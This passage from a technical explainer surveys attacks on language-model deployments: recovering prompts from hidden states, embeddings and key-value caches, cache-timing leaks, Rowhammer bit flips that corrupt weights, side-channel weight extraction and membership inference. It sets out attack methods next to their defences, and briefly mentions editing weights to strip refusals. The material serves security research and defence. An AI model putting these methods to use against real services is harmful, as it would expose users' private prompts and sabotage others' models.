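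The proof also assumes infinitely precise numbers, but computers round them. The final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must share a final state.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of six models and found no collisions. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again finding no collisions. These tests cover a tiny share of possible prompts, but they suggest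 that an attacker is very unlikely to meet a collision by chance.

Coarser rounding can cause collisions, where different prompts produce the same state. When von Strauss rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number, all the prompts in his sample remained distinct. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. He used one scale for each layer, set by its largest value, so a more careful method would probably keep more prompts distinct. When only the weights are stored at 4 bits, the states can still take finely graded values, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models compressed this way.

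### Recovering one token at a time

An attacker who knows that only one prompt fits a hidden state still has to find that prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, avoids searching through them all by using the hidden states at every position. In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the attacker can recover the text from left to right.

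Suppose the toy model has w = 0.6 and the attacker has seen the states 2, 2.2 and 5.32.

1. At the first position, a, b and c would give 1, 2 and 4, so the token is b.
2. After b, the three tokens would give 2.2, 3.2 and 5.2, so the next token is a.
3. After "ba", they would give 2.32, 3.32 and 5.32, so the last token is c.

This takes at most nine trials, although there are 27 possible prompts. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, the maximum is 20 × 50,257, or about a million trials.

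In practice SipIt tries far fewer tokens, because it uses a gradient to choose them. It treats the unknown token's vector as adjustable, moves it to bring the computed state closer to the observed one, and tries real tokens with nearby vectors. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds each on average. Ten of these were random strings of tokens, so the method does not rely on the text making sense. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SipIt tried roughly 270 tokens at each position, about 0.21% of the vocabulary.

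### What the attacker must hold

SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of a known layer. The states can contain some error. In the toy model, the candidates at each position are at least 1 apart, so the right token remains the closest match as long as the error is below 0.5. In a transformer, the error must likewise be less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

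An attacker with only the final state has a much harder task. The toy model's 27 possible final states all lie between 1.96 and 7.84, with an average gap of about 0.23, so a smaller error can hide the answer. The attacker also has no intermediate states to check each token against. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for this case to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends their proof from hidden states to the probabilities a model gives for the next token. That result also shows that the information is present but doesn't provide a fast way to extract it.

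Long prompts are no safer than short ones if the attacker has the hidden states for all their tokens. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of a Llama-3 model. The recovered text scored 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens.

### A continuous search on GPT-2

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) tests an attack that delays choosing a real token. At each position, the attack adjusts a free vector until the computed state is close to the observed one, then looks for nearby tokens and runs the model on them. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps per token and up to 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

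The researchers attribute the improvement to the larger pool of candidates, but the extra steps probably account for much of it. In a separate test, raising the number of steps to 2,000 while keeping 2,000 candidates had already brought the rate to about 84%.

On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate setting of the continuous method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The continuous method's errors were mostly on very common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, whose vectors are close together. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover, and these are often the parts a user most wants to keep private.

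An attacker can also check whether the recovery worked without knowing the original text. After choosing a token, the attacker runs the model on it and compares the result with the observed state. The total error stayed near zero for correct prompts. It jumped after a wrong token and was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt.

### Text embeddings in databases

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search services store embeddings to find passages with similar meanings by comparing vectors. The model that produces them, called an encoder, often averages the hidden states of all the tokens, so SipIt has no separate positions to work through.

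An attacker can train a second model to recover text from its embedding vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced such a method, vec2text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). It guesses a passage, runs the encoder on the guess, compares the result with the stolen vector and revises the guess, then repeats these steps many times. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights but must be able to run it on chosen text.

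A 2025 method called vec2vec removed that requirement. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of one they could run, without any examples of the same text in both spaces. Different encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns, so the method can learn to line up two unrelated collections of vectors. With the best pairs of encoders, text reconstructed from the translated vectors revealed some information about as many as 80% of documents. That is a much looser standard than the exact matches counted for vec2text, but the attacker needs only the contents of a stolen database.

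### The key-value cache

Chatbot servers store another set of vectors that reveal text. For each token, every attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much to draw from each, then adds up their values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in a key-value (KV) cache.

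The cache can outgrow the memory of the graphics processor that runs the model, so services move parts of it to other machines or to storage. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao et al., 2025) reports that services almost always leave these parts unencrypted because encryption is slow. Some run the model inside protected hardware but keep the cache outside it. The researchers consider an attacker, such as the company operating the servers, who can read the cache and has the model's weights. They tried three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

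**Inversion** solves the layer's equations for its input. Suppose a layer computes the value vector (2·x1 + x2, x1 + x2) from a token's vector (x1, x2), and the cache contains (5, 3). Solving the two equations gives (2, 1), which identifies the token. This works in the first layer of older models such as LLaMA-7B. Most newer models store fewer numbers per token to save memory, and if the cache in this example held only the 5, many vectors would fit. In deeper layers, solving the equations gives a hidden state that already includes information from other tokens.

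**Collision** works forwards, much like SipIt. The attacker computes the cache entry for one candidate token after another and looks for one unusually close to the stolen entry. The basic version tests 256 candidates at a time, starting with those with high probability under the model, and accepts one whose distance from the stolen entry is more than three standard deviations below the average. A wrong token passes this test about 0.13% of the time, so if the right token is 64th on the list, the chance of reaching it without a false match is about 92%. If every token were that far down the list, the chance of recovering 20 in a row would be about 18%. An attacker who can first run known text through the service can set a better threshold.

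In an **injection** attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, adds an instruction to repeat the earlier text, and generates a response. This takes a single run but needs the cache from every layer, while a collision attack needs only one layer.

The table gives BERTScores, which measure how closely the recovered text matches the original in meaning. A score of 1 means a match, and random text scored below about 0.1 in these tests. Inversion used the first layer, and the collision attacks used the last.

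| Target model | Inversion | Collision | Collision, better threshold | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, attacked with the original's weights | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
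| LLaMA-2-7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The last two rows show how much the weights matter. If a service built its model from a public one, an attacker with the public model could still recover much of the text, although the better collision attack scored only 0.26 in the middle layer. The weights of a separately trained model were useless, even though its design was similar.

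### Noise, shuffling and encryption

Adding noise to the cache protects it poorly. Luo and colleagues tested noise calibrated by differential privacy, a formal way to limit what data reveals about any individual item. The noise reduced LLaMA-7B's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 0.304 to 0.016, yet the better collision attack still scored 0.99 on the last layer. The attack failed on the first layer, scoring 0.11, but an attacker who has the whole cache can choose which layer to attack.

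They proposed a defence called KV-Cloak, which disguises the cache in blocks of, typically, 16 tokens. If V is a table with one row for each token's vector, KV-Cloak stores

C = S·P·(V·M + A).

S and M are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. P shuffles the rows into a new random order for each block, and A adds a marker to one row so that the server can undo these changes. Sixteen rows can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, which Luo and colleagues considered too many to search. With the defence in place, the text recovered by all three attacks scored no better than random text, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. The defence added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with about 3,000 for standard encryption.

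*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) broke KV-Cloak with a prompt that repeats one token. Every row of V is then the same, so shuffling the rows changes only the position of the marker. For example, if three rows each contain 5 and the marker adds 100 to one of them, the only possible results are (105, 5, 5), (5, 105, 5) and (5, 5, 105). Subtracting one result from another removes the text and leaves only the marker. KV-Cloak's designers had foreseen that shuffling would have no visible effect on repeated tokens and relied on the marker to prevent this, but the marker has only 16 possible positions in a block. Yi and colleagues calculated the secret matrices from the differences between the 16 results.

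With a repeated prompt of 2,048 tokens, the attacker recovered all 16 results in each of 100 trials, while 1,024 tokens were enough in 60. The attacker could then read other users' blocks protected by the same secrets. The attacker doesn't need to reverse any equations for the first layer, because that layer's value vector depends only on the token. The attacker computes this vector for every token in the vocabulary and looks up each row. Across 3,000 real prompts and 11 models, this recovered every token in the complete blocks tested.

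It didn't recover the order within each block. A language model that rearranged the tokens put only 29% in the right place and restored one of 602 prompts completely. But an attacker may not need the order. In a test on 100 invented requests, each containing a password, card number or other private detail, the attacker knew the surrounding words and had a list of 100 possible values for the detail. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker identified the right value in 95 requests and was left with two tied values in the other five.

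The attacker must be able to read the disguised caches of both their own request and the victim's. When Yi and colleagues changed the secrets, the old calculations recovered only 0.4% of tokens, but a new repeated prompt restored the attack. They recommend encrypting caches instead of disguising them, and built a system, VeilKV, that does this and also rejects altered caches. On Llama-3.1-8B, protecting a prompt's cache took 103 to 555 milliseconds depending on its length, compared with 32 to 33 for KV-Cloak. VeilKV's delay is noticeable, but KV-Cloak's shorter delay is of little value to a service whose operator might mount this attack.

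Privacy law may also need to cover hidden states. The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data, and they say hidden states computed from a user's prompt deserve the same protection as the prompt.

### Response times on a shared cache

An ordinary customer can't read the cache but may be able to detect its effects. Many services reuse cached keys and values when two requests begin with the same text, which speeds up the second reply. Some do this across different users. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sends a guess at another user's prompt and times the response. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same opening text. The attacker needs the public tokenizer, which splits text into tokens,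 but not the model's weights.

Each query gives the attacker only one yes-or-no answer, so this attack reveals far less than reading the cache. Luo and colleagues add that a common serving system reuses text only in blocks of 16 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker with no other information would have up to 10⁸⁰ possible blocks to try, which is far too many. But an attacker who knows a form's wording needs at most 100 guesses to learn which of 100 diagnoses a patient entered. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so timing a repeated guess doesn't show whether the patient entered that text.

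Besides response time, the order in which a server handles requests can reveal a user's prompt. Some servers give priority to requests that match the cache, and *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack, PromptPeek, that reconstructs prompts from the resulting changes in order.

The simplest defence is to stop sharing caches between users. Wu and colleagues found that this could make the wait for the first token up to 14 times longer for a 10,000-token prompt on Mistral-7B. Isolation can also fail when customers reach a model through a relay, a service that forwards their requests to the provider. *KeyPooling* (2026) argues that the relay must pass on each customer's cache identity and keep customers' caches separate at every step.

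CachePrune instead shares only the parts of a prompt that a privacy detector considers harmless. In one collection of search prompts, users wrote only 8.8% of the text, and the detector marked 2.3% of that as sensitive. Sharing the rest cut the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing. Anything the detector misses remains exposed. An attacker can also try to infer the hidden words from the shared ones, but this recovered the exact words only 2.2% of the time.

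Reusing the cached keys and values of a passage from the middle of a prompt can also reveal the text before it, because they depend on that text. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) tested this with 100 family names, each appearing only before the cached passage. When the model answered a question using the passage's cache, it revealed 35 of the names. The paper's solution is to compute the cache for a shared document from the document alone, before combining it with any user's text.

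## Changing stored weights by flipping bits in memory

Someone who has a copy of a model can edit its weights directly, for example to remove refusals. An attacker who only shares a computer with someone else's model can sometimes change its weights by causing hardware faults that flip bits in memory. The model's file on disk doesn't change, so the damage lasts only until the server reloads the weights.

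The effect of flipping a bit depends on how the computer stores the weight. A floating-point number has a sign, a fraction and an exponent, which sets a power of two. In the 32-bit format, 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, which stands for 2⁻¹. Flipping the exponent's top bit adds 128 to it and turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷. Many models instead use quantised weights, such as whole numbers from −128 to 127 that the software multiplies by a shared step size. In the usual encoding, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1.

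| Format | Value before | Bit flipped | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| signed 8-bit | 1 | top bit | −127 |
| signed 8-bit | 1 | lowest bit | 0 |

A weight of 10³⁸ swamps every other term in the sums it enters, so the network's answers no longer depend on the input in any useful way. Flipping one bit in 8-bit storage does less harm because it changes a weight by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of the layer's largest weight if the step size is set so that the largest weight is 127 steps.

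### Ranking bits by gradient

Random flips rarely hurt a quantised network. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-18, which cost it less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. When they used the weights to choose the bits, 13 flips out of 93 million bits were enough to reduce it to guessing. Their search repeats three steps:

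1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and multiply it by the amount each bit contributes to that weight. This predicts how much each flip would change the loss.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient if the flip should raise the loss. Run the model to measure the real loss, then flip the bit back.
3. Keep the flip from the layer where the loss rose most.

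The two-input network from the first section shows why the search measures the real loss. At (2, 1), class A leads class B by 2. Suppose the weights are 8-bit whole numbers with a step size of 1. In the first layer, the top bit of the weight from x1 to unit 1 has the largest gradient. A's lead changes by 6 when that weight changes by 1, so lowering the weight by 128 should cut the lead by 768. But unit 1 switches off as soon as its pre-activation becomes negative, and the lead falls by only 6. In the output layer, flipping the top bit of the weight from unit 1 to class A changes it from 2 to −126. The lead falls by 256, as the gradient predicts, so the search keeps this flip.

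The results on ImageNet were similar for four networks. Each number of flips is the median of five runs.

| Network | Bits storing weights | Accuracy before | Flips needed to go below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

The attacker needed the weights and 256 sample images. The search tried to move the model's outputs away from those of the intact model, so it did not use correct labels or training data.

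### Language models with and without the weights

Researchers first attacked language models in the same white-box way. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes one such attack, GenBFA, which reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. *SBFA* (2025) often needed only one flip, and at most seven when limited to 8-bit weights. *SilentStriker* (2025) took 50 flips to bring the larger QwQ-32B below 10% accuracy, but it was also designed to keep the replies natural enough to avoid notice.

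In November 2025, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, presented a grey-box attack that uses no gradients and none of the victim's data or weights. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture, runs it on any public dataset, and finds the layer that most changes the spread (standard deviation) of the activations passing through it. Within that layer, each weight gets the score

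|W| · ‖A‖,

where W is the weight's value in the public copy and ‖A‖ measures the overall size of the activations it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 20 scores 10, while a weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores only 2. The attacker flips the top bits of the highest-scoring weights in the public copy, notes which flips do the most damage, and later flips the bits at the same positions in the victim's model.

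The next table shows results for 4-bit models on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% |

The white-box attacks needed between one and 50 flips, so the grey-box attack seems about as efficient, although the models and tests differ. Almalky and colleagues estimate that the grey-box attack needs about 34 GB of memory for LLaMA-3-8B, half as much as a gradient search, but they do not claim that it does more damage. They needed more knowledge to control which wrong answer a model gave. With access to the test questions, they made Llama-2-7B choose option C every time by flipping two bits.

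The attacker must still know the architecture, have a public model that shares it, find where the victim's weights sit in memory, and flip exactly the chosen bits. Almalky and colleagues argue that the same positions stay vulnerable after a hospital, for example, fine-tunes the model on its own records. Their main evidence is that different public datasets led to nearly the same positions and that the flips hurt performance on many tasks. A test on separately fine-tuned weights would be more convincing. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) offers some support by showing that bit positions chosen on a language model also cut the accuracy of vision-language models built on it by at least half, with no new search.

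An attacker may need even less information. Quantised models keep a small share of their parameters in more precise formats, where a flip can do far more damage. CoarseHammer, the attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), flips random bits only in the memory that holds these parameters. Within 64 flips, it reduced each of four language models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The same number of flips spread over all the parameters did so in at most 12.5% of runs.

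### Rowhammer on graphics processors

These searches identify which bits to flip. The best-known way to flip them is Rowhammer. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Reading one row over and over makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows. If enough leaks before the memory next refreshes those cells, a bit flips. The attacker can therefore change the victim's memory without writing to it, by rapidly reading their own rows.

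Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and each usually flips in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore checks each bit on its list against a profile of the victim's memory chip and skips those it cannot flip. *BitFlipScope* summarises Rowhammer tests that used this kind of search on 11 network architectures, where 2 to 24 flips were enough.

Those attacks targeted a computer's main memory, while most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and turned off its error-correcting code (ECC), which can repair flipped bits. The memory has a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of frequently read rows, but it can track only 16 rows at a time, so the attack repeatedly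 read more rows than that. Across four banks of memory, Lin and colleagues found only eight bits that would flip.

That was enough to ruin image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. One of the eight bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, with these effects on ImageNet accuracy:

| Model | Before | After one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
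| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Flips in the fraction had almost no effect on accuracy. ResNet-50, for example, still scored 80.24%. Lin and colleagues did not search for vulnerable weights. They moved the model to a random position in memory up to 50 times, so that the weak cell held part of a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of a model's accuracy. For floating-point models, flipping the right bit of almost any weight may be enough to ruin accuracy, and knowing the weights matters much less than it does for 8-bit models.

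*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, flipped bits in the tables that control which parts of GPU memory each program may use. This let an ordinary program read and write all of the card's memory, including another user's language-model weights. An attacker with no knowledge of a model could therefore gain white-box access to it. *GPUBreach* also changed a single branch in NVIDIA's code for matrix multiplication, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights.

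Both attacks required ECC to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame ECC by reading the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows used to divert the built-in defence. On the A6000 with ECC off, this produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The card's ECC adds eight check bits to every 16 bytes, which can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, in which case the ECC flips a fourth bit and leaves the data wrong without warning.

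With ECC on, GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card. The researchers also took full control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

### Measuring weights from outside

Hardware can also leak weights to an attacker who changes nothing. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it multiplies. An attacker who knows the input can guess a weight, predict the signal it would produce and compare that with the measurements. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights and biases from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for running models on devices. The attack required physical access, a known architecture, chosen inputs and about 15 million recordings made over ten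 days. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) surveys other attacks that used power and timing to extract whole networks from microcontrollers, or electromagnetic signals to reveal an architecture. Chips that process many weights at once are harder to attack, because the attacker must guess all of them together or place a probe close enough to isolate one part of the chip. The timing of replies from a shared cache exposes users' prompts, not weights.

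### Defences and the access an attacker needs

ECC is still worth using, since it stops the earlier GPU attacks and makes GPUThor much slower. On the A6000, it uses about 6% of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn ECC on.

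NVIDIA changed its advice after GPUThor. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, relays the company's warning that ECC alone is not a complete defence. NVIDIA also recommends monitoring memory errors, reviewing how users share cards, and using an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach. An IOMMU blocks some routes to the host but cannot protect weights stored on the card, and GPUBreach took control of the host even with one enabled.

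Integrity checks can catch bit flips that ECC misses. A server can store a checksum of the weights, recompute it regularly and reload the model if the values differ. *BitFlipScope* tries to locate and repair the damaged part of a language model. The checks have to run often enough to limit the harm, and a checksum of the weights alone would not detect the altered matrix-multiplication code in GPUBreach.

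Quantisation mainly protects against careless attackers and accidents. It removes the exponent bits that make floating-point weights fragile, but Rakin and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of bits per weight (4, 6 or 8) and how many chosen flips an attack needed. Training the network to withstand flips didn't help either, probably because the attacker had 93 million bits to choose from. Random faults can still occasionally be disastrous. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), flipping about three in every 10,000 bits of a small 8-bit language model left it unable to write coherent text in 26 of 500 trials, and some of those failures could be traced to a single bit. CoarseHammer's results suggest giving extra protection to the few parameters that remain in high precision. Almalky and colleagues found that after they protected the weights their search had identified, the next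 search needed more flips.

A customer who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't carry out any of these GPU attacks, because Rowhammer requires the attacker to run code on the same card. To corrupt another user's weights directly, the attacker must also have data in the same memory bank as the model. Some cloud services make this possible by letting users take turns on a card. Giving each customer a whole card, or a separate section of a card's memory, prevents it.

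Whether these attacks work also depends on the hardware. GPUThor flipped bits on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, but not on the newer Ada cards it was tested on or on the A30, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. GPUHammer also failed on the A100, another data-centre card. These failures don't prove that the cards are safe, since the researchers may not have found the right pattern of reads. But the GPU attacks published so far threaten models on shared workstation cards much more than the largest commercial models, which usually run on data-centre hardware.

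## Telling whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that tries to establish whether a particular record, which the attacker already has, was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. But Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that membership alone is rarely a serious privacy risk, so researchers more often use the attack to audit how much a model leaks.

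Researchers still disagree about how much having the weights helps an attacker with membership inference, though it clearly helps with removing refusals or choosing which bits to flip.

### Measuring an attack

An attack gives each record a score and flags it as a member if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a researcher tries two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Flags that are right |
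|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Narrow | 100 | 1 | 55% | 99% |

The broad attack has higher accuracy, but its guess about any one person is little better than a coin toss. The narrow attack misses most members but identifies 100 of them almost with certainty. Attacks are therefore better measured by their true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the narrow attack flags 10% of members, while random guessing would flag 0.1%.

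False positives matter even more when members are rare. Among 1,000 members and a million non-members, the narrow attack would flag about 100 members and 1,000 non-members, while the broad attack would flag about 600 members and 400,000 non-members.

Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC can mislead in the same way as accuracy. In one test by Suri and colleagues, a simple attack had an AUC of 0.666 but found no members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

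### Why the loss might be enough

That simple attack uses only the record's loss. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a low loss suggests membership. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which an attacker with score access can calculate. In the two-input network, class A had a probability of 88%, so the loss is 0.127 if A is correct. But some records are so easy that any model would give them a low loss, so the attacker needs to know what loss to expect from a model that wasn't trained on the record.

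Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under one assumption about training, no attack can beat this comparison, even with the weights. Training involves random choices, so they treated the final weights θ as random. They assumed that the probability of ending at θ is proportional to

exp(−(total loss of the training records at θ) / T),

where T measures how random the training is. The argument then has four steps:

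1. Fix the other training records. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership depend on how likely training was to produce θ with the record, compared with how likely it was without it.
2. The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each record. The factors for the other records appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel.
3. This leaves the target record's own factor, exp(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is its loss at θ. To keep the probabilities adding up to 1, the formula divides this factor by its average over models trained without the record.
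4. That average does not depend on θ, and an attacker can estimate it by training similar models. The weights therefore affect the answer only through ℓ.

An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to average over the possibilities, but this also requires only losses.

When T is 1, exp(−ℓ) is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose training without the record is equally likely to produce either of two models, one that gives the correct label 50% and one that gives it 10%. The average of these probabilities is 30%. If the target model gives 50%, training was 50/30 ≈ 1.67 times as likely to produce it with the record as without. An attacker who started with even odds should then put the probability of membership at 62.5%. If the target gives 10%, the probability of membership is 25%. Reading the target's weights would not change either result.

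The result depends on training being equally likely to end at any two sets of weights with the same total loss. If training favours some of these sets for another reason, the factors no longer fully cancel.

The average in step 3 is too hard to calculate exactly, so Sablayrolles and colleagues tested approximations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, one loss threshold for all images gave an accuracy of 77.1%. Setting a separate threshold for each image, using 30 extra models, raised this only to 77.6%. In a simpler test with 400 images and a logistic regression, a score based on gradients reached 57.0%, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. The gradient score's advantage is consistent with the proof, because a single threshold only roughly approximates the best attack.

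### Gradients and activations as evidence

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, tested how much an attacker gains from access to a model's internals. They used gradients of the loss with respect to the weights rather than the input pixels. Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, and a network with millions of weights can reduce the gradient for each training record almost independently. Records outside the training set tend to have larger gradients.

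Their attack is itself a neural network. For each record, it takes in the target's activations, each layer's gradients, the output, the loss and the correct label. They trained it on records that the attacker already knew were in or out of the target's training set, including half of that set, so the attack assumes an attacker who already knows a lot about the training data. The figures are percentage accuracies, and random guessing would score 50%.

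| Training data and target | Final output | Layer activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Texas hospital records | 63.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Shopping records | 67.6 | 67.6 | 73.4 |

Activations added almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers pick out general features that are not specific to the training data, while the last layers contain much the same information as the output. Gradients added between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives a black-box accuracy of 54.5% for DenseNet, which would make that gain three times as large.)

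The gains are modest partly because the gradient contains some of the same information as the loss. In the two-input network, if A is correct, the gradient for the weight from unit 1 to class A is (0.88 − 1)·2, or −0.24. If training raised A's probability to 99% while unit 1's activation stayed at 2, both the loss and the size of the gradient would fall, with the gradient reaching −0.02. The comparison also uses average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether gradients help an attacker identify more members with near certainty.

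An attacker who watches the weights change during training can learn more. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model on their own data and send updated weights to a server. On DenseNet, a server that recorded five of these updates without interfering reached 79.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 87.3% when the server cut one participant off from the others' updates and altered the weights to raise the loss on the suspected records. If the participant held such a record, its next round of training sharply reduced the gradient on that record.

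### The reply to the 2019 proof

Suri and colleagues argue that the 2019 assumption does not describe stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks. SGD estimates the gradient from a small batch of records and updates the weights with a step size that does not shrink to zero. The weights it reaches depend on the curvature of the loss as well as its value. Two sets of weights with the same total loss can therefore have different probabilities, so the weights can contain evidence of membership that the record's loss does not.

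Their formula adds a comparison of two distances. It estimates where training would have settled with the record and where it would have settled without it, and asks which point is closer to the actual weights. Leaving out the usual penalty on large weights, the score is

ℓ/(1 + μ) − (1/η)·[ ‖H⁻¹g‖²/n + 2·(H⁻¹G)·(H⁻¹g) ].

Here g is the gradient of the record's loss, G is the average gradient from the other training records, and n is the number of records. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature in every direction. The step size η and the momentum μ, which carries part of each step into the next, are settings of the training method. A higher score suggests membership. Although the loss has a positive sign, a higher loss normally lowers the score, because the terms in brackets grow with the loss and outweigh it.

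The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic near its minimum, that training has reached a steady state, and that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the minimum loss. Its picture of SGD is more realistic than the 2019 one, but still idealised.

Suri and colleagues turned the formula into the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) and compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box attack. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's losses on the record are closer to the target's. In this comparison, LiRA used 127 reference models for each target and IHA used none. Each table cell shows the percentage of members found at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, in that order.

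| Data | Loss threshold | LiRA | IHA |
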